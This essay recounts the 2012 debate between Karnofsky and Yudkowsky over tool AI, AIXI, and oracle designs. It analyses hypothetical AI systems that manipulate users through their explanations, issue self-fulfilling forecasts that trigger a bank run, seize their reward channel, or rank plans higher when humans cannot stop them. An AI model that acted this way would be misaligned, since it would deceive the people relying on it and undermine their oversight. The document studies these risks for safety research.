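Yudkowsky objected that describing a tool AI in English, as a program that shows people plans and doesn't carry them out, doesn't explain how the program works. People who worry that it might do something dangerous can reassure themselves by asking whether that sounds like showing or doing, but this tests only the description. The program itself has input from a webcam, a connection to a monitor, and some criterion for choosing what to display, which the designers have to write down.

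Yudkowsky tried to turn "describe the consequences of an action to the user" into something closer to a specification. The program would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The explanation is therefore an action that the program chooses for its effect on the user.

Yudkowsky then went back to the short program that Karnofsky had sent Tallinn in May 2011 and found four components in it that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had yet explained how they would work. They were for understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding a plan without trying every possibility, and explaining the plan to the user. Karnofsky had thought that only modeling the world was beyond what people or computers could already do.

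### Understanding the request and predicting the world

Karnofsky wanted his program to understand a request about as well as a person would. In 2012 nobody knew how to write software that could do this.

One commenter under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argued that much of the problem would resolve itself. A program that can tell a question about curing cancer from one about the curing time of epoxy glue already has to choose the meaning a speaker probably had in mind, and nobody who asks for a cancer cure is likely to mean killing the patients. This is a fair answer to absurd misreadings, and it works better for Karnofsky's program than for many other designs because that program uses its understanding of the request to produce the score. But it doesn't help much with things the user hasn't thought about, such as the school days that the mayor in the flu example forgot to mention.

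Karnofsky pictured the prediction function, the part that had worried Tallinn, as the human method of prediction running on better hardware with more data. Yudkowsky doubted that humans have a single method of prediction. He argued that people make their best predictions and plans by studying a subject, finding its structure and building new tools to exploit it, and that copying the brain's built-in abilities would not be enough to reproduce this.

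A model that can forecast the results of any plan must also be able to predict the people who read the plan. Tallinn had made a similar argument in the emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn). He suggested that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow program, safe only because it fell well short of humans at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or "an oracle in disguise", which seemed safe because the two men were imagining it at work on narrow problems. Karnofsky answered that people might be impossible to predict very precisely, since we are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict what a given insect will do. If he was right, it would be hard to manipulate one particular reader but easier to manipulate a few thousand people reading the same report, because a forecaster can get the average reaction right while being wrong about most individuals.

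### Finding a plan without trying them all

Karnofsky's loop goes through every possible action, which no practical program can do. Yudkowsky said that if he had to design Google Maps, he would start with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding a path through a network. For each partial route, A* adds the distance so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then extends the one with the lowest total. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete route to have the lowest total of all the routes being considered is the shortest.

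If A* is too slow, an engineer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate of the remaining cost by a factor. The search then tends to head more directly for the destination, but the route it returns may not be the best. The route's cost is only guaranteed to be no more than that factor times the cost of the best route.

In an invented example, a driver wants the quickest way to the airport. The search has reached a bridge, 10 minutes from the start and an estimated 9 from the airport, and a tunnel, 16 minutes from the start and an estimated 5 from the airport. The full journey actually takes 20 minutes by the bridge and 22 by the tunnel.

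| Method | Score for the bridge | Score for the tunnel | Route returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10 + 9 = 19 | 16 + 5 = 21 | Bridge, 20 minutes |
| Weighted A*, estimates doubled | 10 + 18 = 28 | 16 + 10 = 26 | Tunnel, 22 minutes |

The driver's goal, the map and the travel times are the same in both rows, so the different answers come from the search method.

It hardly matters if a route to the airport takes two minutes longer than necessary. But Yudkowsky was concerned with a system that plans in every domain, where it has no realistic chance of finding the best possible answer. At best it would find a good answer, which would depend partly on the stated goal and partly on which kinds of solution the program can easily generate. So even a user who has stated the goal perfectly doesn't know which of many high-scoring plans the system will return, and those plans may differ in ways that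 the score doesn't measure.

Rubik's Cube is a purer case because anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of twists leads. But nobody has a perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions, so a program can't simply choose whichever twist brings it closer to the solution. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for all positions.

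Yudkowsky also used the Rubik's Cube example against Karnofsky's prediction function. Nobody finds a 20-move solution by looking at the cube and thinking hard. Computer scientists did the mathematics, wrote a program and ran it on a cluster of machines. A planning oracle that beat humanity's best solutions would therefore have to do original computer science and write code of its own. Yudkowsky granted that humanity had managed this without modifying itself, so the example does not show that an oracle would have to rewrite its own program. But it does make the prediction function look much less like the straightforward formula Karnofsky described to Tallinn.

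A commenter thought the reader's short list left out the point that a system that does extended research, comes up with new ideas and writes programs for internal experiments seems far more effective, and potentially far riskier, than a chess program with a fixed search and a fixed representation of the board. This is probably the best argument for treating a planning oracle differently from Google Maps. Other writers later went further and argued that a powerful enough plan is dangerous whoever carries it out, but in 2012 Yudkowsky concentrated on how the program chooses its answer and presents it to the user.

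### Answers the user cannot check

Karnofsky relied on the user to notice a bad plan on the display. Yudkowsky gave two examples in which the display wouldn't help. In one, Deep Blue advises a player to move a pawn to avoid losing the game, and the player asks why. No one could read the full answer even if it were all on the screen, because it is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has rated with a formula tuned on a huge number of games.

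In the other example, a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The protein's effect depends on the shape it folds into, which people could not work out from the sequence, so they would have to trust the oracle's report.

The protein example leaves out testing. A laboratory could make the protein, measure its shape and test it on cells and animals before giving it to a patient, as drug companies already do with molecules whose effects they can't predict. A user who can't check the answer by reading it could therefore still check it by experiment. Experiments help less when a plan can be tried only once, such as a change to a country's banking system, or when the harm appears only after the trial ends.

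Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A person given a 20-move solution to a scrambled cube can test it by making the moves, but checking that no 19-move solution exists is much harder. So a tool is safest with questions where the user can recognise a good answer and doesn't need it to be the best one. Karnofsky's favourite example, finding a driving route, fits because a driver can see that the route goes to the right town.

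Another commenter defended Karnofsky by pointing to computer vision. A person supplies a picture and a program returns a label, and the calculation in between does not involve the person. The commenter thought a tool that made predictions could work the same way. Someone else pointed out that the human designers of route planners had already worked out how to communicate the answer, by drawing a line on a map. The designers of an AGI that answers questions in any field can't prepare a display for each kind of answer. The program itself would have to work out that a map is useful for one question and a graph for another, which requires some standard of what is useful to the user.

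### Three reports on a shaky bank

Yudkowsky supposed that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, the builders would decide to score plans partly on how understandable they are. He thought other things would then start to go wrong. He borrowed an example from the LessWrong user Viliam_Bur, in which a sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program reports, with near-perfect reliability, that he will die soon and can do nothing about it, because it has predicted that he will despair and kill himself. His suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report that he would die soon true.

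The forecast was self-fulfilling, since it was true because he believed it. Yudkowsky used the example to show what might happen if a program scored its reports on whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs. He also considered two other ways of scoring them. If the score depended on how good the outcome was, the program might say something false that led the user to act in the desired way. If it depended on how happy the user was, the program would have an incentive to talk people into taking drugs.

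A less extreme example shows all three problems. A newspaper asks a program whether a shaky local bank will fail this month. If the newspaper prints nothing, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. The program predicts how readers will react to each of three possible reports, then chooses one. The numbers are invented.

| Report | Stated chance of failure | Real chance once people have read it | Accuracy penalty | Readers' rating out of 10 |
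|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is almost certain to fail | 95% | 95% | **0.05** | 2 |
| The bank will very probably survive | 5% | **15%** | 0.14 | 6 |
| The bank is safe and will soon raise its interest rate | 0% | 30% | 0.30 | **9** |

The accuracy penalty is the average squared difference between the stated chance of failure and the outcome, with failure counted as 1, survival as 0, and each outcome weighted by its probability. A lower penalty is better. For the first report, the penalty is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or about 0.05.

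A program scored on accuracy chooses the first report, which starts a run on the bank. A program scored on the outcome chooses the second, which keeps most depositors calm by understating the danger. The third report is the least accurate but the most popular on the day the paper prints it. Some customers will leave when the higher interest rate never arrives.

The first result is the surprising one, because the penalty is a standard way of rewarding honesty. If the bank had a 20% chance of failing whatever the newspaper printed, an honest forecast of 20% would have an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.72 for a forecast of 95%. But once the forecast affects the bank, the program can reduce its penalty to 0.05 by announcing that the bank will fail, because the announcement makes the failure nearly certain and therefore easier to forecast.

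Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) later worked out the mathematics behind this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, also using the example of a newspaper and a bank. A formula gives the chance of a bank run for each forecast that the newspaper's AI might publish, and only three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, turn out to be right once people have read them. With the penalty from the table, the 10% and 90% forecasts both score 0.09, so accuracy gives the program no reason to choose the one that makes a run unlikely. The program gets the lowest penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is harmful because it raises the real chance of a run to 94.6%, and slightly false because the run is still not certain.

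Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that under any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, there are cases in which a dishonest report scores better than the only honest one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. Chan constructed a simple class of scoring rules that avoids this problem in a model with two possible outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided the forecast has only a limited influence on events. They showed that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. So Yudkowsky's worry was mathematically sound, at least for a program that chooses its reports to get the best score after people have reacted.

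Karnofsky's proposed program, by contrast, scores the plans but not the wording of the report. A forecaster built on the same principle would calculate 20% and print it regardless of what readers would do. Yudkowsky expected something more dangerous because a fixed display would give people answers as hard to understand as Deep Blue's search tree, and the builders would then want the program to choose explanations that people could follow. The central disagreement was therefore whether a program can explain a complicated plan well without predicting how its words will affect the listener. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky returned to this question in the comments, using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

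Yudkowsky wrote that he was not calling any particular failure in his examples certain, only arguing that the problem was harder than it sounded. He also admitted that having to describe the machine in everyday language, as though it were a spirit in a box, handicapped him. He challenged anyone to write out a specification. He said he would ask for the vague parts to be put in mathematical terms and, once the design was clear enough, show a neutral judge how it went wrong. He wanted a judge because, in his experience, designers who heard what was wrong with their idea usually said that of course they hadn't meant *that*.

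The challenge is hard for Yudkowsky to lose, because a safe design described in English does not yet meet its terms. The same standard applies to his reply, since Viliam_Bur's example is a story in English about a program that nobody had specified. The example shows that one way of scoring reports could be disastrous, but not how likely a competent team would be to choose it.

### Does software normally give advice?

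In his third point, Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's complaint in the May essay that the Institute had published almost nothing about the idea of a tool, or about why AGI should work only as an agent. Yudkowsky replied that many people had thought the solution to the problem of AI was obvious, but each had a different solution in mind. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, wanted to merge humans with machines. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. The leading textbook on artificial intelligence discussed the risks for three and a half pages without proposing tool AI. Yudkowsky wrote that tool AI was also not the obvious answer to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, or to science fiction writers like Isaac Asimov who had thought seriously about the subject.

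A commenter replied that two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tool AI was the most likely approach. Their support makes the idea less eccentric than Yudkowsky's list suggests, but not so obvious that the Institute was negligent to ignore it. His defence of the Institute therefore works, but it doesn't settle whether tool AI is a good idea, and he repeated that it might turn out to be the best solution.

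He also disputed the evidence that had made the idea seem obvious to Karnofsky. In an email of June 2011, published in Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky had claimed that "pretty much all software" worked as a partner to humans, making predictions and suggestions and giving people ways to explore them. Yudkowsky suggested looking for counterexamples and found plenty:

- A computer moves data around in its memory without asking the user to approve each change.
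- A car adjusts its fuel mix and corrects a skid without putting a suggestion on the dashboard.
- Factory robots move parts themselves. Nobody sells a bracelet with blinking lights that tells a worker how to move.
- High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds.

He thought people overlook this kind of software because they see only the small part that deals with them. Programmers ask for human advice when it helps enough to justify the wait, but it is usually too slow or adds too little. In his view, programs that relied on human advice mostly couldn't yet do the whole job. Some theorem-proving programs, for example, needed a mathematician to suggest a route to a proof, which the program then followed, making the human the oracle and the machine the agent. He added that AI programmers generally found self-driving cars more interesting than a better Google Maps.

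Yudkowsky wrote about "most lines of code", while Karnofsky was thinking of whole products that people use, so they were partly counting different things. But the examples refute the broad claim in the email, and they weaken the argument that AGI will probably be a tool because software usually is. Whether programs advise or act depends on cost and speed, and both favour acting as programs improve.

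These examples are weaker as evidence about danger. A stability control system can do little except brake a wheel or reduce engine power, and its makers can test it on a track before selling the car. This fits Karnofsky's remark to Tallinn that people let software act once they are very confident it is safe. The examples show that people see nothing odd in removing the human from the loop and tend to do it for ordinary commercial reasons, but they don't show anyone giving wide powers to a system they don't understand.

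### Specialists and the value of approval

Yudkowsky's last point, which he called probably the most important, was that comparing the safety of AI designs takes skills that people build up over years. He hoped his reply had already demonstrated this. Society trains professionals to price interest-rate options, and he thought it should do as much for a problem that could kill everyone. He argued that Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund before founding an organisation that studied charities full time, should know better than most how much amateurs miss when they rely on instinct. The analogy supports having specialists of some kind, but it doesn't settle whether the Institute had the right ones, which a donor reading GiveWell needed to know.

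Yudkowsky also questioned Karnofsky's estimate that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. He agreed that the problem was hard, and wrote that most goals that look plausible at first would kill everyone even if someone proved that the AI would keep them. But he argued that human wishes are finitely complicated and that the number of traps is finite too. He would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 of the world's best people would miss something. This is a good question about the number, but it does little to weaken Karnofsky's reason for it. Karnofsky was worried about people releasing an agent that they had never been able to test, where there is a penalty for guessing wrong.

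Yudkowsky then listed what someone would have to understand before deciding to build a planning oracle. They would need to know how much risk comes from letting a program modify itself. They would also have to compare a program that models its human watcher and searches for plans the watcher could carry out with one that acts on its own plans. Above all, they would need to understand, in technical terms, what difference it makes when a plan has to go through a person first.

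Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what is gained, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on saying it precisely. Karnofsky's case for tools depended on that approval, because nothing else would stop a dangerous plan from being carried out. Karnofsky had assumed that the approval was worth a great deal and Yudkowsky suspected that it was worth less, but in 2012 neither could say how much it was worth.

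## The dispute over AIXI and over testing versus proof, summer 2012

Yudkowsky had challenged anyone to write out a specification of a tool AI. Karnofsky tried in a comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. Karnofsky had complained that the debate, including his own writing, had little formal precision, though he thought the burden lay mainly on the Singularity Institute. AIXI was precise, and Yudkowsky had just cited it as a rare design clear enough for people to see how it would go wrong.

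### What AIXI computes

AIXI works in steps. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. To choose its action at step *t*, it looks ahead to some final step *m* and computes:

aₜ = arg max{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−length(q))

The curly brackets show what each symbol ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

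1. Each *q* is a computer program that might be generating everything AIXI observes. The sum covers every program that, given the actions a₁ … aₘ, would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. For past steps these are the ones AIXI actually received, so any program that gets one of them wrong drops out.
2. The term 2^(−length(q)) is the program's weight. Each extra bit of length halves it, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
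3. The bracket rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the final step.
4. The alternating Σ and max signs work through the future. Each Σ adds up the things that might happen after an action, and each max assumes that AIXI will then choose its best next action.
5. The arg max at the front returns the action that gives the highest weighted total.

In an invented example, AIXI can press a left or a right button and looks only one step ahead, and two programs fit everything it has observed so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button nothing. The other is 12 bits long and predicts that the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left button nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4, the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, the shorter program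 is ruled out and AIXI presses right next time.

The full formula covers infinitely many programs, and no real computer could evaluate it. Yudkowsky (2015) called AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, an idealisation like those in physics problems. He noted that running it would require solving the halting problem, which no computer can do. Karnofsky's proposal therefore assumed that someone had found an approximation efficient enough to count as a powerful AGI.

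AIXI is also not part of the world it predicts, and it has no model of itself. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* illustrates the problem with the standard example that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky used the same example in June 2012. He also wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking to people from the Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A commenter emailed Hutter, who denied ever saying so. Another commenter doubted that AIXI would resist being switched off, since it can't represent that its rewards depend on one particular computer continuing to run. The disagreement shows that even an exact equation does not settle how a machine built from it would behave.

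### Karnofsky's four steps

Karnofsky proposed to use AIXI as follows:

1. Write a program that computes AIXI's best policy, meaning a rule for what to do after anything that might happen. The program prints the policy in a form people can read, and answers questions such as what effect the policy would have on some particular thing. It does both by fixed procedures that involve no utility function, and it contains nothing that could carry the policy out.
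2. Run the program and examine the policy. If it looks destructive, adjust the program, for example by changing the utility function, and run it again until the policy looks safe and desirable.
3. Have something other than the AIXI agent carry out the policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is good reason to trust that AIXI reliably produces safe and desirable policies. After that, more automation may make sense.

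He claimed this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because the developers could learn from experiments. He used AIXI because he wanted a design formal enough for Yudkowsky to point to the exact step where it became dangerous. He was not recommending it as a route to AGI.

Printing the policy in a readable form is difficult. Suppose AIXI observes only whether a light is on or off. A policy for 30 steps needs a separate instruction for every sequence of observations AIXI might have seen by each step, which comes to 1,073,741,823 instructions. Nobody could read that many, so the fixed printing procedure would have to summarise them.

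Another question is where the program would get its knowledge. AIXI learns what its actions do by taking them and seeing what follows. A commenter who worked through the algorithm pointed out that its first action would be practically random, because it has no evidence yet. The commenter also asked whether a tool version would treat its printed text as an action. If so, it would choose the text for its effects, as an agent does. Otherwise, it was unclear what would count as an action for the programs inside it, which predict observations from actions. Karnofsky's third step suggests that the actions could be whatever people do on the program's advice. The early advice would then be close to guesswork, and people would have to follow some of it for the program to learn anything.

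### A score for the sensors

Yudkowsky saw two main problems, and he thought the more serious one was in AIXI's equation. AIXI's programs can represent the world in any way. One might be built on atoms, another on quantum fields or giant moving paperclips. All they have in common is that each predicts the next bit of input. The reward is part of that input. A programmer can change the equation to maximise any function of what AIXI senses, but cannot make it maximise something in the outside world, because nothing in the equation refers to the outside world.

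Suppose the mayor from the earlier flu example connects AIXI to the weekly case count from her town's clinics and subtracts one point of reward for each case. Vaccinating people lowers the count, but so does closing the clinics. If both produce the same numbers, AIXI scores them the same. Karnofsky's second step is meant to catch this, since the mayor would reject a plan to close the clinics. But if she asks what the policy will do to the number of sick people, the program has to answer from AIXI's predictions, which are predictions of the count.

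Yudkowsky described an easier version of the problem, which he said nobody had solved. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. He wanted a design, with unlimited computing power if necessary, that would act to produce gliders in a universe like this. The designers were not allowed to tell it in advance what the universe was made of.

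One commenter had ideas for a designer who knew the rules of the grid, or at least knew that it was a grid with rules of this kind. The commenter had no solution for a designer who knew only what it is like to see a glider, because a machine can produce that experience without a glider. A follow-up in the same discussion used hydrogen instead of gliders. Someone asks a machine for as much hydrogen as possible and defines hydrogen as whatever substance a certain state of mind most likely refers to. Another substance is ten times cheaper to make. The machine could create so many minds in that state, all thinking about the cheaper substance, that the definition would refer to that substance instead.

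Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky was exaggerating how opaque AIXI is, and that Karnofsky had trusted his expertise too readily. People could sample the future inputs AIXI predicted under a policy and read them. If those inputs included all of Wikipedia, for example, people could read likely future articles to see what the policy had done. This would reveal a great deal, but a policy that led to reassuring articles would look as good as one that led to a good world.

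### Which effects to mention

Yudkowsky also objected to the question-answering part of the program. When people ask what effect a plan will have, they mean the effects they care about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Without information that people value music, nothing would prompt the program to report this difference. It might also recommend a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage without reporting that the plan overwrites everyone's music.

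One could tell the program to report every change to a file, but it isn't clear whether that should include changes to its own files. Every action has an enormous number of consequences, too many for a person to hear, so a useful report leaves nearly all of them out. Yudkowsky argued that deciding what to leave out requires much of the same knowledge of human values that a Friendly AI would need.

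Yudkowsky also doubted that a fixed procedure could do the explaining. He wrote that talking doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but that the brain may still be choosing words by their consequences. He thought Karnofsky was picturing AIXI as a spirit full of thoughts that a simple function could expose. He did not rule out a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read without it reasoning about how its words would affect them, though he expected it to be hard to build. He thought this was impossible with AIXI, because its plans are only strings of output signals.

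Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had co-written a paper on oracles, had reached a similar view in May in *Tools versus agents*. He pointed out that a real plan would list steps such as "fund this laboratory", "send this email to that politician" or "type this sequence of commands", rather than "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". The people reading it would depend completely on a summary of the plan, and he concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the entire problem.

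If the program counts a summary as good when people in the future will agree that it was, it could rank highly a plan that rewires people's brains so that they agree. The designers can't solve this by having the program list several summaries for them to choose from, because they don't know what is being summarized. They could train the program on small problems, but this wouldn't guarantee honest summaries of plans that affect the whole future. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best people could manage.

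Armstrong's most original argument was about plans that people can stop halfway. An agent could carry out a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. If a tool proposed the same plan, the people carrying it out would become suspicious after the first two deaths, even if the summary had disguised its purpose. The plan would therefore fail, so the tool would not rank it highly. This did not reassure Armstrong, because the remaining plans would be ones that people could not stop, or would not want to stop until it was too late. Most plans would also work better with a superintelligence supervising them, so the tool would tend to rank plans higher if they brought people back to it for more advice.

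This argument works only if the score accounts for whether people will follow the plan. As a commenter under Armstrong's post noted, Karnofsky's tool scores plans, not its own report, so it could list the plan to kill Abdul and a person could reject it. The problem of the summary remains either way. Armstrong thought a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, and that an oracle was a more sensible alternative to study.

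### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky agreed that the problems Yudkowsky described were not trivial and sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought ordinary software developers had solved them many times. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as he does, and he could not understand a dump of its calculations. It still makes good predictions about the real world, and the map on the screen shows him what it predicts and why. Developers build an interface, look at what the program does, and improve it. They don't try to prove it safe and useful before they run it. He considered this both safer and faster, and asked why AGI should be different.

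Google Maps is a weak answer to the objection about sensors, because its designers never faced that problem. They decided in advance that the program would represent roads, junctions and travel times, and they knew to display time and distance because those are mostly what drivers care about. AIXI has no such predefined concepts. Karnofsky had a stronger case about AI in general, since nobody had to build an AGI like AIXI, and Yudkowsky agreed that not every design would share its faults. Yudkowsky concluded that people have to examine an equation much more carefully before they assume it does what they want.

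Yudkowsky was more worried about the way Karnofsky was arguing. He called it "reference class tennis", in which each player picks a different set of past cases and insists that AI belongs with them. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, and expected many competing AIs living near subsistence. Kurzweil grouped it with technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate, and expected everyone to benefit. Karnofsky grouped it with software that gives advice. Yudkowsky said he could have a productive conversation with Bostrom, who had a more favorable view of oracles, because the two of them proposed a particular design and tried to work out what it would do.

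Some readers objected that this would rule out any use of past experience. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something narrower, with three signs: everyone has a different favourite comparison, AI differs more from the examples than the examples differ from each other, and the speaker uses the comparison to shut down further argument. Asked whether Karnofsky had done any of this, he said the first was obviously true, the second was open to legitimate dispute, and there were small, forgivable traces of the third.

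Yudkowsky also drew a comparison with a contest in which Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. The winning entry blended 107 different algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations and had used them to improve it, but neither man had checked. Even if Karnofsky was right, the people who understood the recommendations were the specialists who had built the system, while the user of his tool might be a non-specialist, such as a mayor.

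Yudkowsky intended to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers. He wanted to restrict it to concepts that people could follow, monitor important events, and slow it down enough to allow the monitoring. He expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and possibly where his plans would fail. In his experience, hardly any other AI project treated it as necessary. Karnofsky also wanted a system that people could inspect, but he expected normal development to produce one, while Yudkowsky expected it only from a team that made it a priority.

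### Testing and proof

The Institute was less confident in its plan than the word "proof" suggested. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a proof would not guarantee safety. He wanted a proof that a self-improving AI's goals would survive each rewrite of its code. He thought the AI *might* work with such a proof and would certainly fail without one. Most of the safety would have to come from proving the right thing.

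Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach from normal software, but he did not see why that should favour proofs over experiments. He asked the Institute for detailed examples of existing algorithms for which building, inspecting and adjusting had not worked and something closer to proof in advance had been necessary.

A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software. At the time, security experts were criticising a chat program called CryptoCat for not warning users that cryptographers had not properly checked it. Cryptography suits the Institute's case because ordinary testing reveals little about whether a program is secure. An insecure program sends and receives messages just as well as a secure one, and its users may discover the flaw only after someone has read their messages.

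But neither example shows that proof is enough. Another commenter listed ways an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. The proof may assume perfect random numbers that the hardware does not supply, or it may ignore how long a calculation takes, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out the key. The Shuttle's programmers ran its software through extensive simulations before any launch. A commenter compared this to having a perfect box in which to test an AI, which nobody had. The Shuttle's software also could not detect that it was in a simulation and behave differently.

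Readers on both sides pointed out that complex programs almost never work properly the first time. Karnofsky's supporters saw this as a reason to fear an AGI that people switched on after checking only a theory, while the Institute's supporters saw it as a reason to fear experiments, because a sufficiently powerful system might leave no one able to correct the mistake. The four-step procedure deals with this danger while people are still reading each policy. The last step is riskier because a long record of good policies is evidence only about the kinds of problems people have already tried and the level of power the system had then, and people would be relaxing their checks just as they began to trust it with more.

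Which approach is better therefore depends partly on how AI develops. If systems become more capable gradually, and their early mistakes are visible and limited, developers can learn from them as Karnofsky described. If a system passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable, or its faults stay hidden until then, there may be no useful experiments in between. AIXI could not help predict which will happen, since the equation describes an agent at the limit of intelligence and not how people would reach that limit.

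### Positions in August 2012

On 10 July Muehlhauser published a longer reply to the rest of Karnofsky's essay. He argued that Karnofsky's fear of a carefully checked Friendly AI depended on the tool proposal, because the danger of such an AI, however great, counted against the Institute only if someone had a safer plan. Karnofsky answered on 1 August that even if tools turned out not to be safer, future progress in AI might make possible better approaches that nobody had thought of yet.

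Muehlhauser also said that people had misunderstood the Institute's purpose. He said it was considering a self-improving agent with Friendly goals as only one approach, and that choosing the best one required the kind of expertise it wanted to bring together. The Institute could also study tools, so the tool proposal was less of a threat to it. Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms had less force against such a broad mission, but thought that it called for a more impressive organisation. Muehlhauser had pointed to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians, and an annual conference. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

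In a separate comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful the tool approach would be. Both were predicting a technology whose details were mostly unknown, he wrote, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He still believed that tools were a coherent idea and distinct from oracles, but admitted that he had had limited success in formalizing the distinction. He now faulted the Institute only for failing to anticipate the stronger criticisms, not for failing to answer every possible one.

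He also replied to readers who thought agents would outcompete tools because agents do not have to wait for people. He expected the tool approach to produce a capable AGI sooner. Even if he was wrong, he still thought, as in his essay, that the Institute's work on Friendliness would probably be of little value. He noted that the Institute had not addressed the point about speed in any official response, although Muehlhauser had agreed with a version of it in the comments.

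Yudkowsky still allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he thought its developers would need specialists in AI safety. Karnofsky thought its safety would depend mainly on how competent and careful the developers were, and that it was unclear what an outside team of specialists would add. In his reply to Muehlhauser, he wrote that the Institute's approach was more dangerous than traditional software development and that promoting it would increase the risk from AGI.

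## Bostrom's oracles, genies and sovereigns, 2012 to 2014

While Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were studying oracles, which are much like the tool AI in dispute. An oracle is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. (LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with first suggesting the name.) *Thinking Inside the Box*, which the three published in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, examined and criticised several methods of controlling an oracle. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous.

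Armstrong (2013) was firmer in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the shorter companion paper. He called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, though not particularly safe, because people could still fall into traps, give in to manipulation, or come to depend on the machine. "Strictly" is easy to defend if the two machines have the same abilities and goals, because an unrestricted AI can also talk to people and has other ways of doing harm. But this compares only the machines. In his next treatment of the subject, Bostrom also considered the people who would own them.

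Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, divided possible systems into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. He wanted to know which offered the best prospects for safety, and was writing mostly about systems far more capable than people in every field. Two kinds of safeguard are important in his comparison: *boxing*, which confines a system so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel, and *domesticity*, which gives it goals that severely limit what it tries to do.

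### Oracles

The simplest oracle in Bostrom's scheme answers yes or no, perhaps with a measure of its confidence. An oracle that takes open-ended questions also needs a way to rank true answers by usefulness. A list of the positions and momentums of nearby particles could be accurate, but it wouldn't help someone who asked about the next election. Bostrom thought that anyone who could build a machine to answer every kind of question in ordinary language could probably also build one that understands reasonably well what people intend.

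An oracle for a single field is easier to imagine. Bostrom's example was an oracle that accepts mathematical problems in formal notation and instantly solves almost any that the world's mathematicians could solve together in a century. Pocket calculators and search engines are weak, narrow oracles that already exist.

An oracle is attractive partly because its goal can be fairly simple: to give truthful answers, avoid manipulating anyone, and otherwise have little effect on the world. Its designers could, for example, restrict it to a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. But even a simple goal can go wrong. An oracle designed to be as accurate as possible across all its future questions would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. Bostrom suggested giving it only the goal of answering a single question, then restarting the same program for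 the next one.

A harder problem is that the designers would have to define "resources" and "effect on the world" using their own understanding of physics. Scientists once took phlogiston for granted, and a superintelligence might discover that some of today's categories rest on similar mistakes. Its goal would then have to keep its original meaning when translated into the new physics. Yudkowsky had pointed out a related difficulty with AIXI, whose designers have no way to refer to anything beyond its inputs.

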